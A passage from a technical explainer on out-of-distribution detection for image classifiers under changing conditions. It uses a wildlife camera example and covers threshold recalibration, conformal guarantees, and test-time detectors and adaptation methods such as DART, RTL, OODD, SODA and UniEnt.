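| JNLPBA | 85.3% | 88.9% → 90.3% | 16.5% → 6.6% |

BC2GM and JNLPBA have almost the same AUROC, but their precision at the old threshold differs by 12 points. On BC5CDR, precision was perfect only because the scorer accepted just five names.

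New thresholds helped on NCBI Disease, where recall rose sevenfold and precision fell by nine points. They made results much worse on BC2GM, a dataset of gene names, which the scorer hadn't seen in training. Cao and colleagues also tried samples of 25 and 50 documents, but average precision stayed below 95% on every dataset at all three sample sizes.

Precision is hard to target because it depends on how common correct names are, which changes between datasets. A strict threshold also accepts few names, so a small calibration sample gives a poor estimate of precision at that threshold. The camera's owners would have the same trouble if they required half of all flagged photographs to show new species. A 5% false rejection rate is easier to set because it depends only on the scores of known animals.

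### Setting a new threshold at the new site

The simplest remedy is to collect photographs of known animals at the winter site and set the threshold so that about 5% of them score below it. Someone has to confirm that each photograph shows a known class but doesn't have to record which one.

With more photographs, the owners can set the false rejection rate closer to 5%. With 99 independent photographs and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the actual rate will be between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten. With 999 photographs and the threshold at the fiftieth-lowest score, the range narrows to between about 4% and 6%. Because repeated photographs of one animal aren't independent, the owners should spread the sample over many visits.

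They could skip the labelling and use the lowest 5% of all photographs, but this fails if many of the photographs show new classes. The table continues the normal example, with the two groups still 3 apart.

| Share of new classes in the sample | Known animals flagged | New classes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 50% | almost 0% | 90% |

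The threshold flags 5% of all photographs, whatever they show. If a share π of the photographs show new classes, and π is above 5%, the detector accepts at least 1 − 0.05/π of these new-class photographs, even if it ranks them all perfectly. When π is 10%, it accepts at least half of them.

If one photograph in a thousand shows a wolf, the effect is negligible and the owners can skip the labelling. But a camera trap can also record many photographs without an animal. If the classifier has no "empty" label, these count as a new class too, and the owners should remove them before setting the threshold.

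The deployment method of Mittal and colleagues works on a similar principle. It uses the training cities to choose what share of pixels to keep, then keeps that share in the new city without using labels there. In the nine cases they tested, this lowered the error rate on shadow pixels by an average of 19.9 percentage points. The method discards the least confident pixels, so some improvement was almost certain, and the test mainly measures its size.

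Some detectors contain other numbers that need updating along with the final threshold. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three scores after subtracting each one's average on known-class images and dividing by its standard deviation. It also stores a cut-off for each score that affects the score's weight. Gursoy and Mansard explicitly assume that the images used to calculate these values represent the known-class images met in use. If the owners change only the final threshold, the detector still combines the scores using daytime values. Updating these values could change how the detector ranks images, so the owners would need to update them before setting the threshold on separate photographs.

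### Conformal thresholds and exchangeability

Conformal methods turn the same procedure into a guarantee. The owners score n photographs of known animals and set the threshold at the j-th lowest score, where j is 0.05 × (n + 1), rounded down. If the next photograph of a known animal is exchangeable with those n, meaning that every order of the n + 1 photographs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank among them. The detector flags it only if it ranks among the lowest j, so

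false rejection rate ≤ j / (n + 1) ≤ 5%

The smallest sample that allows any flags at this level is 19 photographs, which gives j = 1. With fewer, the detector can meet the guarantee only by accepting everything. The guarantee is an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a rate well above 5%.

The method requires exchangeability, but the scores don't have to follow a bell curve. Daytime photographs aren't exchangeable with night-time ones, so a threshold set by day loses its 5% guarantee at night. The false rejection rate can rise by up to the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. In the normal example, that distance is 0.38 when the scores fall by 1, so the upper bound on the rate rises from 5% to 43%, while the actual rate is 26%.

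*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested a conformal threshold on a frozen network that finds objects in road scenes. The network isn't an OOD detector, and the threshold was meant to limit the share of real objects it missed to 20%. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds for each type of weather missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every type. On another dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night.

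Separate night-time thresholds brought misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A conformal threshold controls one kind of error, however large the other has to become. For the camera, a guarantee on false rejections likewise does not limit how many wolves the detector accepts.

This approach needs labelled images from every condition. Taylor and colleagues needed the position and class of each object, but the camera's owners would only need to confirm that each photograph shows a known class. If new classes remain in the sample, the guarantee applies to a random photograph from the mixture instead of a random photograph of a known animal, and the detector accepts more photographs of new classes, as in the table above.

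The system also has to identify which condition applies to each new image. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera image alone but couldn't isolate fog. Identifying the condition is easier with the wildlife camera if it records when it switches to infrared. The owners can then use one threshold for day and another for night. A single threshold calibrated on both could flag 5% of images on average, but almost none by day and 10% at night.

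Other conformal methods give less weight to calibration images that seem unlike the current ones. According to Taylor and colleagues, these methods' error bounds still depend on an unknown distance between the old and new conditions, so choosing the weights involves guesswork.

### Choosing a threshold by the cost of mistakes

The owners may also have to reconsider the 5% target. Taylor and colleagues propose a setting that states how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Call that number c. If a photograph has probability p of showing a new species, accepting it has an expected cost of c × p and flagging it costs 1 − p, so the detector should flag it when

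p ≥ 1 / (1 + c)

The best threshold depends on how common new species are, even if the scores stay the same. With the original distributions and c = 100, the threshold should be about −1.50 if 1% of photographs show wolves, which flags 6.7% of known animals and catches 93% of wolves. If only 0.1% show wolves, it should be about −2.27, which flags 1.2% of known animals and catches 77% of wolves.

This method requires much more information than setting a threshold from a false rejection target. Taylor and colleagues fit their probabilities on 21,831 labelled images. The camera's owners would need labelled examples of both known and new species, and an estimate of how often new species appear. Probabilities fitted at the old site could also fail at the new one, as they did for the shadow networks.

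### Thresholds updated from human feedback

People already label the flagged photographs, and the owners can use these labels to move the threshold. Suppose 1,000 photographs from the winter site include 10 wolves, and every score has fallen by 1. At the old threshold, the detector flags about 257 known animals and nearly all the wolves. The owners can see from the labels that about a quarter of the known animals are false alarms, and lower the threshold until about 50 known animals remain below it. They need no further labels for this, provided that almost every accepted photograph shows a known animal.

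The owners can also update the threshold continuously. After each photograph that a person identifies as a known animal, a simple rule sets

new λ = old λ − η × (e − 0.05)

where e is 1 if the detector flagged the photograph and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the step size. A false alarm lowers the threshold by 0.95η and a correct acceptance raises it by 0.05η. The two balance when the detector flags 5% of known animals.

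Adding up these steps over T photographs gives

average false rejection rate − 5% = (first λ − last λ) / (η × T)

This equation holds whether or not the photographs are exchangeable. If the threshold moves from −1.645 to about −2.645 with η = 0.1, the average rate over 1,000 photographs is about 6%. A larger η makes the threshold adapt faster but fluctuate more. As with a single conformal threshold, the average can hide a low rate by day and a high one at night.

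The rule needs to count accepted photographs as well as flagged ones. The owners can check a random sample of the accepted photographs and weight each one to represent those they didn't check. If they check one in ten, for example, each counts as ten. If they skip labelling and treat every photograph as a known animal, the rule settles at flagging 5% of all photographs, with the same results as an unlabelled sample that contains new classes.

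The owners can keep labelled wolves from distorting the threshold by leaving them out of the calculation. But they can't tell from the wolves among the flagged photographs how many others the detector accepted. At the original error rates, if 1% of all photographs show wolves, about one accepted photograph in 1,070 shows one, so the owners would have to check thousands of accepted photographs to estimate how many wolves they are missing.

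## Updating the detector while the classifier stays fixed

A new threshold can't help if night-time foxes score below night-time wolves. Some detectors try to correct the ranking by learning from unlabelled photographs from the new site, without changing the classifier's weights. These detectors learn from their own guesses, so their early mistakes can average out or build up. Others, such as the one in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), also update part of the classifier as conditions change.

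### DART: two moving reference points

Lee and colleagues published DART in March 2026. They had noticed that corruption moves the features of both known and new classes, but the two groups stay apart along the line that joins their averages. If d is the vector between the two averages and κ is the largest variance of either group along it, a cut halfway between them puts at most

4κ / ‖d‖²

of each group on the wrong side. For averages 8 apart and a variance of 1, that is at most 6.25%.

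The owners of the wildlife camera don't know the true averages at the winter site. DART estimates them with two prototypes, which are running averages of the features of images it takes to be ID and OOD. It keeps one pair for each of several layers of the network. The first batch of images sets them up:

1. Compute MSP for every image. Split the images into two groups with Otsu's method, which chooses the cut that leaves the least variation within the groups.
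2. At each layer, average the features of the high-scoring group to get the ID prototype, and those of the low-scoring group to get the OOD prototype.

For every later batch, DART does the following at each layer:

1. Measure each image's distance to the two prototypes, d_ID and d_OOD, and compute its relative distance score, RDS = 1 − d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD).
2. Split the images with Otsu's method again, this time on RDS.
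3. Leave out images that are unusually far from the prototype of their group.
4. Average the remaining features in each group, and move each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.

The image's final score is its average RDS over the layers. An image at a distance of 2 from the ID prototype and 6 from the OOD prototype has an RDS of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. An image equally far from both gets 0.5.

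Using several layers helps because corruptions affect them differently. In tests on CIFAR-100, noise did more damage in later layers, while motion blur and brightness changes did more in earlier ones. With textures as the new classes, the standard deviation of AUROC across the 15 corruptions was about 17 points for DART and 26 for the strongest single layer.

### When the prototypes swap places

DART labels each batch using prototypes derived from its own earlier labels, so one labeling mistake can cause more in later batches. Suppose the detector uses one layer with one feature. By day, every fox and the fox prototype are at 0, and every wolf and the wolf prototype are at 8. At night, the feature value of every photograph rises by 8, which puts the foxes at 8, where the wolf prototype is, and the wolves at 16.

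The foxes are now exactly at the OOD prototype, so they score 0. The wolves are 16 from the ID prototype and 8 from the OOD prototype, so they score 0.33. DART labels the wolves as known and the foxes as new. The ID prototype then starts moving towards the wolves, while the OOD prototype stays on the foxes, so DART repeats the mistake on every later batch.

DART can recover from a smaller shift. If every photograph moves up by 6 instead, DART gets the first two night-time batches wrong, but by then the ID prototype has moved close enough to the foxes for it to get the third batch right.

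DART guards against a lasting swap with a step called flip correction. Every tenth batch, it computes a reference point by averaging the images that MSP rates as familiar. It swaps the prototypes if the ID prototype is more than twice as far from this reference as the OOD prototype and also less similar to it in direction. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, flip correction raised average AUROC from 74.33% to 77.69%. With house numbers as the new classes, the gain was about eight points.

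Flip correction fails if MSP is higher for new images than for known ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that this explains DART's AUROC of 0.29% when only the known images were severely corrupted. The corruption probably lowered the known images' MSP so much that the check did not detect the flip. At the winter site, the same could happen if foxes stay further from the infrared lamp than wolves do.

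### DART's results

Each batch in the main tests contained 200 severely corrupted images, 100 from known classes and 100 from new ones. On ImageNet-1K with the RegNetY network, DART averaged 89.05% AUROC over five new-class datasets, compared with 80.01% for ODIN, the best fixed detector. FPR95 fell from 59.31% to 19.16%. DART's AUROC was only 66.63% on ImageNet-O, compared with 99.43% on textures.

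On CIFAR-100, DART averaged 77.69%, well below the 83.56% of OODD, another detector that updates itself. DART's FPR95 was slightly better, at 52.73% against 54.43%.

DART also did well with CLIP, using the MCM score instead of MSP for the first labels. It averaged 96.30% on corrupted images, compared with 81.43% for plain MCM and 77.14% for AdaNeg, an adaptive detector designed for image-and-text models. Since AdaNeg did worse than plain MCM, adapting to the test images doesn't guarantee an improvement.

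These figures average the AUROC within each batch, so they don't measure whether scores are comparable across batches. A camera that uses one threshold all winter needs comparable scores. DART's scores change whenever its prototypes move, so a threshold set in December may flag a different share of known animals in January.

In a separate test, more like a camera feed, DART received images one at a time after a small set of start-up images, half of them from new classes. The researchers computed a single AUROC for the whole stream. With 200 start-up images and uncorrupted test images, AUROC was 93.92% on iNaturalist and 76.12% on Places, compared with 95.28% and 96.31% in the batch-by-batch test. The drop on Places may come partly from the different way of measuring.

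### Rare and varied new classes

DART needs images from both known and new classes to place its two prototypes. On a ResNet-50 with iNaturalist as the new classes, AUROC stayed between 93.88% and 97.04% when known classes made up 20% to 80% of each batch, but fell to 70.31% when their share rose to 90%.

Otsu's method always returns two groups, even when there is only one. If a batch contains only known animals and their scores follow a bell curve, the method splits the scores at the average and labels half of the animals as new. Both prototypes then describe known animals, and the boundary between them might separate large foxes from small ones. If one photograph in a thousand shows a wolf, about 82% of batches of 200 contain no wolves.

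Setting up the prototypes with balanced data reduces the problem. Lee and colleagues used five balanced batches, then moved the prototypes by 5% per batch instead of 20%. AUROC was 96.21% when 90% of the images were from known classes and 89.20% when 99% were. But five balanced batches of 200 contain 500 new-class images. At one wolf per thousand photographs, the camera would have to take half a million photographs to collect that many. The owners could use archived night photographs of other animals, but they would have to choose them by hand, and those animals might not resemble the ones that turn up.

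A single OOD prototype also works less well when the new classes have little in common. AUROC was between 91.15% and 94.80% with two new-class datasets mixed in each batch, but 68.08% with all five mixed. Lee and colleagues consider such a mixture unlikely in practice. A forest camera will rarely photograph house interiors, but it may well photograph wolves, hikers, birds and empty snow in the same week.

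Detection performance also depends on the starting score. In another ResNet-50 test on corrupted images, AUROC was 88.04% with MSP as the starting score, 93.81% with ODIN, and 84.39% with energy.

### RTL: smoothing an existing score

The robust test-time linear method (RTL) corrects the scores of an ordinary detector such as MSP. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that such scores are roughly a linear function of the classifier's final features. They treat the rest of the score as error:

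s_i = z_i · β + ε_i

Here s_i is the original score of image i, z_i is its feature vector, β is a list of weights and ε_i is the error. RTL uses linear regression to find the β that best predicts the original scores, then replaces each score with the prediction z_i · β.

Suppose four photographs each have one feature, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and original scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The best β is about 0.177, and the new scores are 0.18, 0.35, 0.53 and 0.71. The third photograph originally scored below the second and now scores above it. If the third shows a fox and the second a wolf, the regression has corrected their order.

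Fan and colleagues prove when this works. Suppose the true linear scores put every known image above every new one by at least a margin t, and the errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size of at most ν. With probability at least 1 − δ, RTL then ranks every image correctly if

t/ν > 2√(2r · log(2r/δ))

where r is the number of independent directions in the features. For r = 2 and δ = 0.05, the margin has to be about 8.4 times the size of the errors.

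Covariate shift can easily break the assumption about errors. If MSP gives low scores to nearly all night-time foxes, its errors depend on darkness, which the features encode. The regression then learns to treat dark images as unfamiliar, and training it on more photographs only reinforces the mistake.

RTL produced large gains on ordinary images, but not for every detection score. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, it raised MSP's average AUROC from 79.29% to 86.71%. RTL++, a variant that leaves out the images with the largest apparent errors before fitting, reached 87.38%. On CIFAR-10, however, RTL lowered ODIN's AUROC from 90.96% to 86.10%.

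An online version stores two running totals, ZᵀZ and ZᵀS, where Z and S stack the feature vectors and scores of all images so far, and recomputes β from them after each batch of images. On CIFAR-100, it raised MSP from 75.67% to 83.31% with batches of 32, close to the 84.50% reached with all the images at once. The totals give every past image equal weight, so if the camera moves after 10,000 photographs, the first 1,000 from the new site make up only 9% of the data used to compute β.

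RTL copes better than DART with a shortage of new classes, but it needs many images in total. *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the change in MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 for samples with five known images to every new one:

| Known images | New images | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | −4.90 points |
| 200 | 40 | −2.43 points |
| 500 | 100 | +2.22 points |
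| 10,000 | 2,000 | +6.11 points |

The classifier in this test has 128 features, so with only 60 images the regression can reproduce every original score exactly, including the mistakes, and the scores don't change. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the owners might have to collect several thousand photographs before RTL helped.

In a separate test with 5,000 images, RTL raised MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 6.08 points when 10% of the images were new and by 0.50 points when 80% were. At 90%, it lowered AUROC by 1.66 points.

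### OODD: a list of suspicious images

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, extend the KNN detector with a second set of stored features. The first set comes from the training images and never changes. It contains features of the cropped training images that the classifier labels most confidently. The second is a list of the least familiar images the detector has received so far. The score is

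S(x) = similarity to the training set − similarity to the suspicious list

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between feature vectors. OODD uses the k-th most similar entry in each set, with k = 5 for the suspicious list.

Suppose a daytime fox has similarities of 0.90 and 0.50, and a wolf has 0.85 and 0.80. The first similarity, to the training set, barely separates them, but subtracting the second gives final scores of 0.40 for the fox and 0.05 for the wolf.

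OODD adds a new image to the list if it is less similar to the training set than at least one image already there. Once the list is full, the new image replaces the one most similar to the training set. OODD starts the list with crops of training images that are hard for the classifier to label. These crops made little difference overall. On ImageNet-200, far-OOD AUROC was 95.47% with them and 95.45% without.

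On the standard CIFAR-100 benchmark, OODD raised KNN's far-OOD AUROC from 82.40% to 93.64%. Near-OOD AUROC rose much less, from 80.18% to 82.10%, because near-OOD images are less likely to be among the least familiar in the stream.

The list has a fixed length, so when new classes are rare it fills mostly with images of known ones. In the CIFAR-100 tests it held 512 images. If one photograph in a thousand shows a wolf, the first 10,000 include about ten wolves, so at least 98% of a full list would show known animals. Yang and colleagues found that detection declined for the same reason when they made the list very long. They also mixed 100 new images into 10,000 known ones and report that AUROC settled after some early fluctuation, but new images were still ten times as common in that test as wolves are in the camera's photographs.

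Night-time photographs could cause a worse problem. If darkness makes foxes look unlike the training set, the detector adds them to its list and lowers the scores of later foxes for resembling them. It lowers the wolves' scores too, but the foxes' scores may fall further because the list contains so many foxes.

Lee and colleagues compared the three methods on corrupted images, with half of each batch from new classes. The table gives average AUROC. The last three columns are for networks with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. ViT-Tiny and Swin-T are transformers.

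| Method | RegNetY, ImageNet | WideResNet | ViT-Tiny | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | 78.32% | 62.29% | 58.69% | 63.62% |
| OODD | 73.71% | 83.56% | 72.43% | 53.79% |
| DART | 89.05% | 77.69% | 68.60% | 81.28% |

OODD does best on two networks and is close to chance on a third. Its results probably depend on how well the stored training features still match the corrupted images. AugMix training may have kept the WideResNet's features stable. RTL's figures on the three CIFAR-100 networks are within two points of MSP's, so most of its gain on ordinary images disappears there.

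### SODA: passing scores between neighbours

*SODA* (Goodge, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for 3D scans. It uses ULIP-2, a model that matches point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface) to written class names. ULIP-2 was trained on computer-designed objects, and its accuracy fell from 94.27% on synthetic objects to 73.83% on real scans, which have noise, gaps and background clutter. The model had mostly lost the connection between the scans and the names, but real scans of the same class still had similar features, so SODA uses the scans' similarity to each other.

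Each scan starts with its highest similarity to any known class name. SODA then links the most similar 2% of all pairs of scans and repeatedly updates the scores:

new score = 0.2 × original score + 0.8 × average score of linked scans

A chair with an original score of 0.3, linked to scans that average 0.8, moves to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. Because the original score always counts for a fifth, the scores settle without all becoming equal.

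The full method also multiplies each score by the scan's average similarity to its ten nearest synthetic objects from the known classes. Real scans close to the synthetic objects had more accurate labels, so this gives more weight to scores that are likely to be right.

Goodge and colleagues tested SODA on 15 classes of real objects, treating five as known and ten as new. They repeated the test with a different five as known. The table gives the average of the two tests.

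| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to class names | 82.1% | 71.0% |
| With neighbours | 86.5% | 58.7% |
| With synthetic objects | 86.7% | 60.5% |
| With both | 90.5% | 40.4% |

The AUROC in the first row was also the best of any competing method. Using neighbours or synthetic objects alone raises AUROC by about four points, and using both in SODA raises it by nearly the sum of the two gains.

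Sharing scores between neighbouring objects can't help if the neighbours' scores are also wrong. On synthetic objects with jittered points, the name-based score was close to chance at 49.2%, and using neighbours changed it to 48.6%. SODA reached only 60.5% with synthetic objects as a reference.

SODA also needs all the images before it can score any of them, so it suits a hospital working through an archive of scans better than a camera that has to send alerts. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so 1,000 images make about 500,000 pairs and 100,000 make about 5 billion. A single wolf image is also hard to score correctly, because its nearest neighbours might all be foxes, whose high scores would raise its own.

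### What each method needs

The storage figures for the first three methods are for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50.

| Method | Source of first guesses | Images needed | Storage | Need for new-class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | MSP | batches, usually of 200 | 0.04 MB | many at the start, then some in most batches |
| RTL | any fixed score | hundreds or thousands in total | 17 MB | small |
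| OODD | similarity to training images | a stream long enough to fill the list | 5.3 GB | enough to fill much of the list |
| SODA | similarity to class names | the whole test set | features and links for every image | several that resemble each other |

DART is the easiest to install beside a camera, and Lee and colleagues put its extra computation at 0.02% of the classifier's. But it is also the most at risk when wolves are rare. RTL needs new classes the least, but the evidence that it works under covariate shift is the weakest. OODD has to store features of half the training images, so an owner who never received those images can't build it. SODA can run without its synthetic reference objects, but it scored four points lower without them in the test above.

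### How long mistakes last

DART is the only one of the four that uses its updated scores to choose what it learns next. This lets it follow a gradual change, and Lee and colleagues report only modest fluctuations when the new classes changed suddenly partway through a stream. It also means that if the prototypes get swapped, they stay swapped unless flip correction corrects them.

RTL learns only from the original scores, so its earlier mistakes don't affect what it learns later. Random errors average out as images accumulate, but a consistent bias, such as one against night-time images of foxes, remains. SODA starts again with each set of images, so an error can spread to neighbouring images in that set but not to later sets, such as next month's scans.

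OODD decides which images join the list by comparing them with the fixed training set, so a wrong entry doesn't affect which images enter later. But the entry can stay for a long time because the least familiar images are the last to leave. A badly blurred fox from the first night could still be on the list in spring. The same rule can keep out new classes that appear later. Yang and colleagues ran three new-class datasets through the detector in sequence and found that each benefited most when it came first. For photographs of places, AUROC was 85.16% in first position and 80.19% in last, compared with 79.43% without OODD.

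The owners can limit this damage by keeping separate stored data for day and night and by starting afresh when they move the camera. They can also use false alarms that people have already identified to check whether the prototypes have swapped. If confirmed foxes usually get a DART score below 0.5, they are closer to the OOD prototype than to the ID one, and the two prototypes have probably swapped. This check needs no photographs of wolves, but it can't show whether the detector would flag a wolf.

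## Using detector scores to decide what the classifier adapts to

Updating only the detector can't correct the classifier's labels. Retraining the classifier could, but it usually requires labelled photographs. Test-time adaptation is a compromise that changes a small part of the model using unlabelled photographs from the new site. Some of these photographs may show wolves, so the system needs to choose which ones the classifier learns from, and it can use a detector score to do so. Researchers call this open-set test-time adaptation.

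### What adaptation changes

Most methods adjust the normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network. A batch normalisation layer turns an activation a into

γ · (a − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the activation's mean and standard deviation, and training sets γ and β. A deployed classifier normally uses the μ and σ stored from training. Adaptation can replace them with values from the current batch of photographs, and it can also adjust γ and β.

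TENT, a widely used method from 2021, does both. It has no labels to learn from, so it makes the classifier's predictions more certain by minimising their entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. Minimising it makes the classifier more confident in its current labels, which can help if it already labels most night-time animals correctly.

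### What it does to the wolf

One step of entropy minimisation, applied directly to the logits, changes the logit of class c by

η · p_c · (log p_c + H)

where η is the step size. This raises the top logit unless all the classes are tied, whether or not the top label is right. The table applies two steps with η = 5 to the night-time fox and wolf from the earlier three-class example.

| Photograph | MSP at the start | After one step | After two steps |
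|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, night | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wolf, night | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

At the start, a threshold of 0.80 accepts the fox and flags the wolf. After two steps, it accepts both, and the classifier labels the wolf "fox". Real adaptation changes parameters that the classifier uses for every photograph, so learning from one wolf can also raise the scores of other wolves.

Wolves also distort the normalisation statistics. Suppose an activation averages 2 for known animals and 6 for wolves. In a batch with equal numbers of each, μ is 4, so subtracting μ gives the known animals an average activation of −2 instead of 0.

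In *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) identify these two problems as the reasons adaptation goes wrong when a stream contains new classes. Much of the later work starts from their solution, UniEnt.

### UniEnt: opposite signals for two groups

UniEnt handles each batch as follows:

1. Compute each image's features with the original classifier, before any adaptation.
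2. Find the highest cosine similarity between the features and any class prototype. The prototypes are the final layer's weight vectors, so this takes no training data.
3. Rescale these similarities to run from 0 to 1, and fit a mixture of two bell curves to them. The curve with the higher mean represents known classes.
4. Minimise entropy for images that more likely belong to the higher curve, and maximise it for the rest.

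The last step minimises

L = (average H of likely known images) − λ₁ · (average H of likely new images) − λ₂ · H(average prediction)

The final term keeps the classifier from giving every image the same label. It also favours a balanced mix of labels, which could reduce accuracy at a site where nine in ten animals are deer.

A variant, UniEnt+, replaces the hard split with weights. If an image has probability π of belonging to a known class, its entropy gets a weight of π − λ₁(1 − π). With λ₁ = 1, an image with π = 0.9 has a weight of 0.8, and an image with π = 0.5 has a weight of 0, so it has no effect through the first two terms.

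Gao and colleagues tested UniEnt on corrupted CIFAR images (CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C), using equally corrupted images of house numbers as the new class. The new class made up half of each batch. The table shows accuracy on the known classes, then the AUROC of the adapted classifier's energy score.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.73% / 77.89% | 53.25% / 60.55% |
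| New μ and σ only | 84.20% / 80.40% | 57.16% / 72.45% |
| TENT | 79.38% / 65.39% | 54.74% / 65.00% |
| TENT on likely known images only | 85.04% / 81.80% | 59.30% / 86.09% |
| UniEnt with TENT | 84.31% / 92.28% | 59.07% / 89.28% |

On CIFAR-10-C, TENT without a filter gave lower accuracy and AUROC than no adaptation. Leaving out the likely new images was enough to restore accuracy. Maximising the entropy of predictions on those images then raised AUROC by a further 10 points but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, probably in part because the filter had labelled some known images as new.

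### When the filter rejects known classes

UniEnt's filter uses the original classifier, which has learned nothing about the new conditions. In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2025) tested this filter on CIFAR-100-C, with corrupted textures as the new classes. It labeled more than half of the images from known classes as new, so UniEnt trained the classifier to be less certain about those images.

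An alternative is to filter with the adapting classifier itself. This worked well for the first 300 batches, which covered three types of corruption, but then errors built up. When the classifier was uncertain about an image, the image went into the "new" group. Training then made the classifier even less certain, so similar images went into that group too. Filtering with a copy whose weights were a running average of the adapting classifier's was more stable but lagged behind each change in conditions.

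Lee and colleagues combine the two in primary-auxiliary filtering. A prediction counts as certain if its entropy is below 0.4 · log C, where C is the number of classes.

| Adapting classifier | Averaged copy | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| certain | certain or uncertain | minimise entropy, with more weight if the copy is certain |
| uncertain | uncertain | maximise entropy |
| uncertain | certain | none |

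They also blend the logits of the original classifier, the adapting one and the averaged copy to choose the final label. On CIFAR-100-C with house numbers, each part contributed to the result:

| Filter | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.76% | 67.69% |
| Adapting classifier only | 26.27% | 82.98% |
| Averaged copy only | 55.83% | 97.11% |
| Both | 58.27% | 97.61% |
| Both, with blended labels | 62.59% | 97.61% |

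The first row is TENT, which scored 54.74% in Gao and colleagues' version of this test. The objective they describe for ordinary adaptation includes the term that keeps predictions varied, which may explain part of the difference. For UniEnt, both papers report about 59% accuracy and 89% AUROC.

The fixed cut-off also fails to separate the night-time fox from the wolf in the example. It is 0.44 for the camera's three classes, and the fox has an entropy of 0.59 and the wolf 0.78, so both count as uncertain. If the averaged copy's output for the fox also counted as uncertain, the classifier would learn to be less certain about the fox.

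Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that no single score is reliable enough, because severe shifts make the classifier uncertain about images from known classes while it remains confident about some images from new ones. They average similarity to the original prototypes with the adapting classifier's uncertainty. They measure performance with OSCR, which credits an image from a known class only if the system both accepts it and labels it correctly. Their method beat the strongest earlier methods by 2.08 points on the CIFAR benchmarks and 1.28 points on a 200-class benchmark.

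### The trade-off between accuracy and detection

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested the filters separately from the classifiers adapted with them. On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers as the new images, UniEnt's filter caught 77.04% of new images, but only 68.50% of known images were both accepted and correctly labelled, compared with an accuracy of 84.64% without rejection. The filter in OSTTA, a 2023 method that drops images whose confidence falls after an update, caught 52.61% of new images, and 51.98% of known images were both accepted and correctly labelled.

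A method can filter poorly and still improve accuracy. On ImageNet-C with corrupted images of similar new classes, OSTTA had the highest accuracy of the methods tested, 38.3% against 18.2% without adaptation. But its AUROC was 43.0%, below chance and no better than the unadapted classifier's 43.5%. Owners who judged OSTTA by accuracy alone would miss that the detector was useless.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why the two goals conflict. Ignoring the bias, the logit of class c is

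z_c = ‖w_c‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_c

where w_c is the class's weight vector, h is the image's feature vector and θ_c is the angle between them. Adaptation leaves w_c fixed. It could raise the top logit by turning h towards the right class, but in their tests entropy minimisation mostly made h longer, for new classes as well as known ones. Longer vectors raise the top logits of both groups, so they don't help energy or maximum logit to separate them.

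ROSETTA adds one loss that turns the features of images likely to be from known classes towards their class average, and another that shrinks the features of images likely to be from new classes. On ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy from UniEnt's 47.53% to 48.01% and AUROC from 56.33% to 57.35%. These gains are small, and the filter may be limiting them. Even with the best possible entropy threshold, Zhao and colleagues could correctly sort only 67.08% of ImageNet-C images into known and new.

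They also adapted a network that labels each pixel in images of real driving scenes. On night scenes, the overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones was 40.70% with TENT, 40.60% with UniEnt and 40.71% with ROSETTA. Gains on artificial corruptions may therefore be a poor predictor of gains on real night scenes.

Li and Shelhamer changed the trade-off by giving each class its own independent probability, so that all the probabilities can be low at once. On CIFAR-10-C, this raised TENT's AUROC from 70.02% to 83.01% and lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. The method requires refitting the final layer on the original training data, so owners who never received those data can't use it.

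### DOCO: adapting a prompt

Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, leave every weight unchanged. Their method, DOCO, adds eight learned vectors, called a prompt, to the series of image patches that a vision transformer processes. For each batch after the first, DOCO does the following:

1. Compute features with the current prompt, and measure each image's distance to the nearest class prototype.
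2. Split the distances into two groups with k-means clustering. The closer group is likely known.
3. Label the likely known images, then update the prompt on them with one training step.
4. Score and label the likely new images with the updated prompt.

The update moves the mean and standard deviation of the features back towards values stored from 300 unlabelled training images. A second term keeps the similarities between images as they were without the prompt. Without this term, the update might distort the features of a batch of only foxes and deer to match the statistics of a more varied training set.

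DOCO does not learn from images it flags as new, but it applies the same correction to them. If darkness changes all features in the same way, removing its effect should leave the wolf looking like an unfamiliar animal in ordinary light.

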